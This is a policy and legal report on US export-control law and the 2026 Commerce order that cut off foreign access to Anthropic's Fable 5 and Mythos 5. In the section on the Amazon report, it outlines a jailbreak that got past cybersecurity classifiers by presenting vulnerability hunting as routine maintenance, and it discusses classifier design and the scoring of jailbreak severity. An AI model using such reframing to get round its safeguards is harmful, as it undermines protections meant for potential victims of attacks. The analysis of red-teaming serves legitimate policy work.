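# Export controls, nationality rules and allied access to frontier AI models

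## How export control law works, and what an AI model is to it

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale, shipment or disclosure of goods and knowledge to foreigners. The United States has two main systems. The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of "dual-use" items such as machine tools, encryption software and advanced computer chips, which have both civilian and military applications. An AI model that can write a company's software and also find holes in an adversary's networks is an obvious candidate for the Commerce Department's system.

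For years, the export controls that mattered to AI companies covered hardware, especially chips for China. Then in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. The arguments that followed, about citizenship, allies and lists of approved users, depend on a few legal terms, most of which officials wrote with machine parts, blueprints and source code in mind.

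### Holding a model and using one

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer stores it as a set of files containing its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model.

Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights from a data center in Virginia onto a drive and takes it to a recipient in Toronto. The recipient loads the files onto local machines and needs nothing more from the developer. They can then run the model continuously, retrain it to remove its safeguards, or copy it for someone else. The developer sees none of this and cannot get the files back.

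Suppose a person in Toronto types a prompt into a chat window. The prompt travels to a server in Virginia, which runs the model on it and sends the reply back across the border as text. This is called hosted access, and it is how most people and businesses use the strongest models. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The provider can log the exchange, refuse to answer, close the account, or switch the model off for everyone.

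In ordinary speech, both people in Toronto "have" the model, but for an export lawyer the first case is fairly easy and the second is hard. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, the policy strategist Hoefer (2026) attributes the difficulty to officials having built the rules around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, so that a service anyone can call at any moment fits them awkwardly.

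### The statute, the regulations and the agency

Congress granted the power to control dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* describes this authority as broad and notes that, unlike earlier export control statutes, the act has no expiration date. The act's statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, is to use controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy.

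The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It also decides license applications and brings enforcement cases.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, nearly every item in the United States and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world is "subject to the EAR". Items include commodities, software and technology. Being subject to the EAR only means that BIS has jurisdiction, and most goods can go to most places without a license. Before June 2026, roughly the same was true of an unpublished model from an American laboratory. BIS had jurisdiction over it, but in practice it could go to most customers.

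The EAR does not generally cover technology or software that is "published" under section 734.7, meaning that its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example by posting it on an open website. The exceptions are some encryption software and files for making firearms. On its face, the exclusion exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, from controls that can still apply to models whose developers keep the weights private.

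### What counts as an export

BIS's definition of "export", in section 734.13 of its regulations, covers both sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, even within a single office. Related terms cover what happens after an item has left the country. The examples below assume that a file of model weights counts as controlled technology.

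| Term | What it covers | An example with a file of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States, in any manner | A laboratory in Virginia sends the file to a server in Toronto |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A laboratory in San Francisco opens the file to an engineer there on a work visa |
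| Reexport | Shipping or transmitting an item from one foreign country to another | The Toronto firm sends the file on to Paris |
| Deemed reexport | Releasing technology or source code, in one foreign country, to a foreign person of another | The Toronto firm opens the file to an Indian engineer working in Canada on a temporary permit |
| In-country transfer | Changing the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country | The Toronto firm hands the file to a company in Montreal |

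An ordinary export is defined by where the file goes, so sending it to an American citizen in Toronto still counts. For a deemed export, BIS treats the release as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release to an engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as an export to Canada.

The deemed-export rule depends on what counts as a "release". A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing. Handing over "access information", the EAR's term for things such as keys and passwords, needs the same authorization as handing over the technology itself if the giver knows that an unauthorized release will follow.

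Under the definitions that the Bureau of Industry and Security applies, a "foreign person" is any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, a category that includes refugees and people granted asylum. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and any company or other body that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organized to do business there. A French citizen working in the United States on a temporary visa is therefore a foreign person, but one with a green card is not.

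News reports about the June order mostly said "foreign national", as did Anthropic's statement. The passage of the order letter reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) used the legal term, requiring a license for transfers to any "foreign person" wherever located. But a later Commerce letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), referred to "foreign national employees". The difference has no legal effect, because the EAR treat the two terms as synonyms. However, "foreign national" is misleading because its ordinary meaning includes millions of permanent residents, to whom the rule does not apply.

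Where a model fits among these terms is less settled. The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item (among other activities), and software as a collection of programs. Weights are numbers that no programmer wrote, so neither definition fits them perfectly. BIS's list of the forms technology can take includes "models", but the word appears between "diagrams" and "formulae", so the drafters presumably meant engineering models. Even so, Rozenshtein regards the weights as the technology itself and the cleanest fit for export control, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release.

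The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which programs run. If model weights are technology, a laboratory may need a license before a foreign engineer in its own building opens the file. It would not need one if weights are closer to object code, although sending the file abroad would still be an export.

### List controls and end-use controls

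An item subject to the EAR can require a license in one of two ways. The first is by being listed on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Each entry describes items by their technical properties, and its license requirement depends on the destination and applies to every exporter. Model weights had their own entry from January 2025. Commerce said it would not enforce that entry, and according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally removed it in November 2026.

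The other way depends on who will receive the item or what they will do with it, and the item itself can be ordinary. In October 2026 BIS announced a $2 million settlement with Lambda Research, an American maker of optical design software, over 66 alleged violations. Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026) explains that the software was "EAR99", or that the parties believed it was. EAR99 is the label for items that no list entry describes. Lambda could have sold the software to most of the world without a license. But its customers included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, BIS's public register of foreign parties that exporters may supply only with permission. The shipments included USB dongles that unlocked the programs, and BIS treated these as access information.

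Other controls of this kind depend on what the item will be used for. One is section 744.22 of the EAR, which Commerce cited in its June letter to Anthropic. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), bars anyone from sending any item subject to the EAR to the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries without a license, if the sender knows the item will end up there. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of denial. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the item will reach one of these services, and BIS can infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts.

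This second route is more flexible for a government facing a new technology. To add an entry to the control list, officials must first describe the technology in technical terms that will hold for every exporter. An end-use control already covers everything subject to the EAR, so they need only identify a recipient or a use. Its weakness is that the exporter has to know, or have reason to know, who will receive the item. BIS can get around this by telling the exporter directly.

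### The is-informed letter

Under section 744.22 and several nearby sections, BIS "may inform" a company that it needs a license for specific exports because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the items will reach a forbidden use or user. Trade lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter. The practice has a statutory basis in the U.S. Code, which directs Commerce to have processes for informing persons of a license requirement "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation.

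The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains how the letters work. Each one specifies the items or activities it covers, the policy BIS will use to judge license applications, and how to apply. A letter binds only the company that receives it. Ignoring it is the same as breaking any other license requirement and can bring administrative or criminal penalties. BIS also sends "red flag" letters about suspicious customers, which require the company to make further checks but do not themselves create a license requirement.

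Before 2026 the best-known letters concerned semiconductors. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public restriction. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia said the government cited a risk that the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) could report this because the chipmakers disclosed the restrictions in investor filings.

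Anyone can read a published rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whereas a letter goes to one company. That company's competitors, its customers and foreign governments learn of the letter only if somebody tells them. The statute that provides for individual notice also directs Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of policy changes, which gives officials a lot of discretion.

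Letters also take effect quickly, because BIS need not ask for public comment first. A shipment already on its way must stop when the letter arrives. The law firm Miller & Chevalier wrote in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that BIS had probably used letters on AI chips to prevent stockpiling while officials worked out a new policy. Letters can also go out with little internal review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the June letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

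BIS can also issue public rules quickly, so the speed of a letter is easy to overstate. It released a long rule on advanced chips and data centers on November 16, 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. But the affected companies could read the full text. They also had a 90-day transition period, which the recipient of a letter may not get, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advised clients to use it to check which existing arrangements would need a license.

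A letter is separate from the general rules, so it can also remain in force after they are dropped. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation on worldwide access to AI chips, which opened the way for some sales. BIS later issued guidance on the license requirements it considered still in force. An Nvidia official told the Reuters reporters Freifeld and Potkin that the guidance changed nothing for the company, which could not have shipped the chips anyway because Commerce had already imposed a license requirement on it by letter.

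## The order of June 2026 and the eighteen days it lasted

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter naming two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30. For two weeks of that period, no customer anywhere could use either model. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the flaw that prompted the order was, who warned whom, and whether the company refused to act.

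### One model, two levels of safeguards

Anthropic has used the name Mythos for two releases. It released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, but only through Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell it generally. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the Commerce letter, replaced Mythos Preview on June 9.

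Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone the same day. According to its launch announcement, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a Fable 5 request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

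The safety of selling Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on its classifiers. A jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, could in principle give any subscriber some of what Anthropic had reserved for Glasswing. Before the launch, Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behavior, and they had found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short testing period, and Anthropic wrote that preventing them completely was probably impossible. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time.

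Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about Fable 5's June 9 release date several times and that the government did not object. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, gives a stronger version, in which the government helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. It is unclear what such an approval would have consisted of, because President Trump's executive order of June 2 had set up voluntary testing of frontier models before release and avoided creating a license.

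Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute about military uses of its models. A newer dispute concerned access to Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved 111 organizations, many of them overseas, to get the model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House threatened export controls over that company's access a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the access without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency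 was already pressing for emergency export controls by the time Fable 5 came out.

### The Amazon report and the letter

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon has not discussed the report publicly. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who founded Luta Security and sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees. Anthropic had shown her the paper privately and asked for her opinion.

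Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

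Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. The government learned of it on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and added that the hacking abilities of all laboratories' frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

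Amazon may not have started testing on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Kessler, the head of BIS, later played down Jassy's part. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

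Accounts of Friday, June 12 conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Another official complained that Anthropic had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

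Amodei spoke to senior officials that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent replied, according to the Politico account that Nolan cites, that Amodei was making a bad decision, but Fable 5 stayed online.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It contained the license requirement for foreign persons and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited powers over emerging technologies and the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. The letter did not describe a jailbreak or say what Anthropic would have to fix.

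The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Some of its own staff were also foreign nationals. That night, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models kept running.

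### How serious was the flaw?

The public learned the administration's case mainly from David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, who posted an account on X the next day. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" issued the controls. Sacks wrote, as Rozenshtein quotes him, that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he thought it strange for a company that advertised its concern for safety to call that minor.

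This account was secondhand. Sacks opens the post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces in part, by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true. Unnamed officials made similar claims. The most far-reaching, reported by Fox Business, was that the workaround had opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

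Anthropic's reply on June 12 was that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had looked at a demonstration, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that people already knew about, and it said other public models could find them with no bypass at all. It published more detail on June 30, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after testing other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report:

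- Many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. They included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.
- All eight of the models it named could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. One was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from the reported use of Fable 5 that was not already on sale elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, however, and had an obvious interest in the outcome. The results also may not hold for harder problems, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on an easy problem and fail on a hard one. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, which is a sensible way to check whether safeguards hold because the tester knows what is there to find. This method provides much less evidence about how far the same trick would go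 on difficult code that nobody has examined.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, addressed this gap in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a particular flaw is real, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete automated attacks. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. His account contradicts the officials who spoke of full cyber abilities. Moussouris, who had read the paper, also saw in it only the ordinary work of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix.

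The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. When members of Congress pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and an official may consider any flaw unacceptable in a model of this kind. CAISI's verdict is known only through Anthropic, though. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) to two White House officials cites reports that CAISI had instructions to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

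The two sides' accounts of whether Anthropic refused to act differ less than they seem to. Nobody disputes that Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials asked. A source close to the company says it never refused to fix the flaw, and that the first call included a demand to withdraw the model but no details of what was wrong. Officials took the company's argument that the flaw was minor as a refusal to deal with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that pausing access or moving to fix the problem would have prevented the whole episode.

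### The open letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group of security professionals led by Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and the number later passed 100. The signers included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a security researcher at Nvidia, and Moussouris.

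The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as SC Media reported. They said Amazon's researchers had unlocked secure code review, which should not count as an offensive capability. They argued that similar help was available from GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi, and that taking away the best tool would hurt defenders, who obey the rules, more than attackers, who could use something else.

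The researchers' requests had worked because they were the kind defenders make. Moussouris argued that no one could block them without making the model worse at repairing software, which proved partly right. Export controls had gone wrong this way before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their controls, added "intrusion software" to its lists in language so broad that it also covered reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris had served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

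Anthropic's critics pointed out that the company had itself spent two months describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who remarked that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. The open letter's claim that the models were not unique is also hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The two claims are compatible only if Fable 5, with its safeguards working, is distinguished from Mythos 5, and the Commerce letter did not make that distinction.

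### From the flaw to the user

Within about a day of receiving the order, Anthropic had two different accounts of what would end it. On the first night, an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks. No change to Fable 5 could meet that condition. The next day, Sacks wrote that the restriction could be lifted once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

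The order's terms also fit the flaw poorly. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the letter did not restrict Americans. It barred British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. It also covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing members already had with the cybersecurity safeguards off, so they did not need a jailbreak. A restriction on Mythos 5 makes sense only as a decision about which organizations should have it.

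Some of this may reflect the legal powers Commerce had. Export control law lets officials decide which foreigners get a technology, but it gives them no general power to recall a faulty product from the American market. But there is evidence that access was a concern in its own right. The letter mentioned foreign military intelligence. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. It was unclear which group, or how officials knew. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

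Officials then extended the principle to future models. One told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they were below Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The executive order ten days earlier had avoided creating one, a result Sacks had worked for.

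By the Monday and Tuesday, the debate over the order had spread beyond software vulnerabilities. Politicians in France and Britain asked what it meant to depend on a model that Washington could switch off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order had made the government's program for exporting American AI irrelevant. Senator Mark Warner doubted the motive for the order, noting in remarks reported by CyberScoop that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, although the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company.

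Anthropic accepted limits on access and a role for the government in setting them. Project Glasswing was a list of approved users, which the company drew up in consultation with officials. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that a private letter with no stated findings was not such a process.

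### The repair

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can yet build. On June 18 Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging future jailbreaks. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

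Anthropic's timeline lists no return of Fable 5 before July 1, although some news reports say it returned earlier with checks on users' nationality. The timeline gives the lack of a reliable nationality check as the reason for shutting the models off.

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general.

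The new classifier raises more false alarms. Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through this "safety margin" before it reaches anything dangerous. The company had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and in its view the Amazon technique only got inside the margin. The new classifier also blocks the part the technique reached, so it stops more harmless coding and debugging requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Moussouris had said that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic did block it, with the kind of side effect Moussouris had predicted, and promised to reduce the false alarms over time. In July, Moussouris was still complaining that the restored model slowed defenders down.

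### Scoring a jailbreak

The two sides had spent much of June disputing whether a jailbreak was "serious" without an agreed definition of the word. On June 30 Anthropic proposed a definition, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
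| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | A narrow target | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much human effort it takes to mount an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

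Amazon's finding would get mixed scores under the June 30 proposal. On Anthropic's evidence, it scores low for capability gain. Ease of weaponization could be rated high or low, because the request that got past the safeguards was simple but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards. Discoverability was high once the press had described the method. The proposal set no weights for these criteria, so the overall rating is unclear.

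The two sides differed most on capability gain. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with what is already available, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as rival models improve. Officials who worry about the total amount of hacking help in the world may not accept that comparison, and Jassy's warning to Bessent about all frontier models supports the opposing view. The proposal also does not specify who assigns the scores. Anthropic said it would use them to decide how fast to respond, and promised to start deploying countermeasures in the worst cases as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it gave no score at which a government should step in.

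### The terms of release

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the controls ended. It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they could test both before release. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would set up teams and set aside computing power for joint research. And it would work toward a shared, voluntary standard of security and testing for all frontier developers. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing.

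Lutnick described the agreement in firmer terms than Anthropic, which had written of collaboration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet these commitments.

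In his public statement, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would end up with the wrong users, and barely mentioned the jailbreak. In the same statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute or published rule required Commerce to approve an AI model before its release.

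At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government had any authority to make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not come forward.

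## Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce never released its June 12 letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on June 16. In the key sentence, which News Times reproduced, Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports and deemed reexports.

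HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) paraphrases the clauses that define these terms. The clauses use the EAR's ordinary definitions, with the two models named as the item, and contain no separate rule for people who use a model over the internet.

The letter restricted foreign customers only if hosted use already counted as an export. Otherwise, Anthropic could have kept serving them and applied for licenses only when it wanted to move the model's files or show them to foreign staff. Anthropic instead read the letter as an order to cut off all foreign nationals. That was prudent, since officials had spent the day asking the company to take Fable 5 down and had threatened criminal penalties in the letter.

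Commerce's next letter, on June 26, showed that officials meant "export" to include access to the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's statement that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" Mythos 5 to certain organizations and their foreign national employees. Those employees would be using a hosted model, so Anthropic needed the exemption for them only if Commerce regarded that use as an export.

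### The two stated grounds

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet on the main control lists. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, and Congress gave the example of telling a person that a license is required. Commerce can therefore use this power by sending an is-informed letter. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

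However, the power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" of the same section, 50 U.S.C. § 4817. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies take part in a standing process to identify this technology, using public and classified information. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

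In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had completed the process before it treated Anthropic's models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. S&P Global reported Kessler's view that Commerce's letter needed no interagency review. That may be true of such letters in general, but section 4817 requires the agencies to act earlier, when they decide which technologies are "emerging".

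The government could reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for public comment. That is reasonable given the purpose of interim controls, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording, in which they are one way of controlling technology that the agencies have already identified.

The second power is section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, or in a military-intelligence end use there. Those countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and those under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. Canada, France and Japan are not on the list.

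BIS also defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining items on the US weapons lists in support of a military intelligence service. Someone who uses Fable 5 to look for security holes in a hospital's network is not obviously doing that. But the section also covers any use by a military intelligence service itself, such as Russia's GRU, and this part best fits the government's concern.

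Commerce's best argument for a worldwide rule rests on the word "diversion". If a machine sold to a company in Singapore is likely to end up with Chinese military intelligence, BIS can require a license for the sale to Singapore. Hosted access is even easier to divert, because a Russian officer needs only somebody else's login. But that login could just as easily belong to an American, and the order did not cover American users. Describing every export to every foreigner as "specific exports" is also a stretch.

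The licensing procedure in section 744.22 is a poor fit for civilian users. An applicant must provide everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial. If Commerce had applied these rules as written, Anthropic would have needed to describe a Toronto children's hospital's military-intelligence connections when applying for a license to serve it, and the application would have faced the same presumption.

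The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it says that requiring a license for every foreign person on these grounds, whatever the country or end use, is unprecedented.

Even if both grounds were sound, they would only let Commerce require a license for an export. The government would still have to show that something was exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes three possible exports: the weights, the running model, and the potentially dangerous content the model produces.

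### The weights

The weights are the easiest of the three to treat as controlled technology. A control on them would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, and perhaps a partner company that holds a copy, but not ordinary customers of a hosted model.

Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention their weights. The Biden-era control-list entry had covered weights, and Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item separate from its weights and source code. The difference may only be loose drafting, but the government could not have justified cutting off the public with a letter that covered only weights.

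The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument looks weak for Fable 5 because the exclusion requires the model's files to be available to anyone who wants to copy and redistribute them. Anthropic had offered the service to everyone, but it had not made the files available in this way.

### The running model

To apply export controls to customers, the government had to argue that letting people use a hosted model counts as exporting it. It could argue this in two ways under the EAR.

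BIS's *Export* (section 734.13) requires an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States. When a developer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the text of the answer crosses the border but the model stays where it was, so the provider has not exported the model in this sense.

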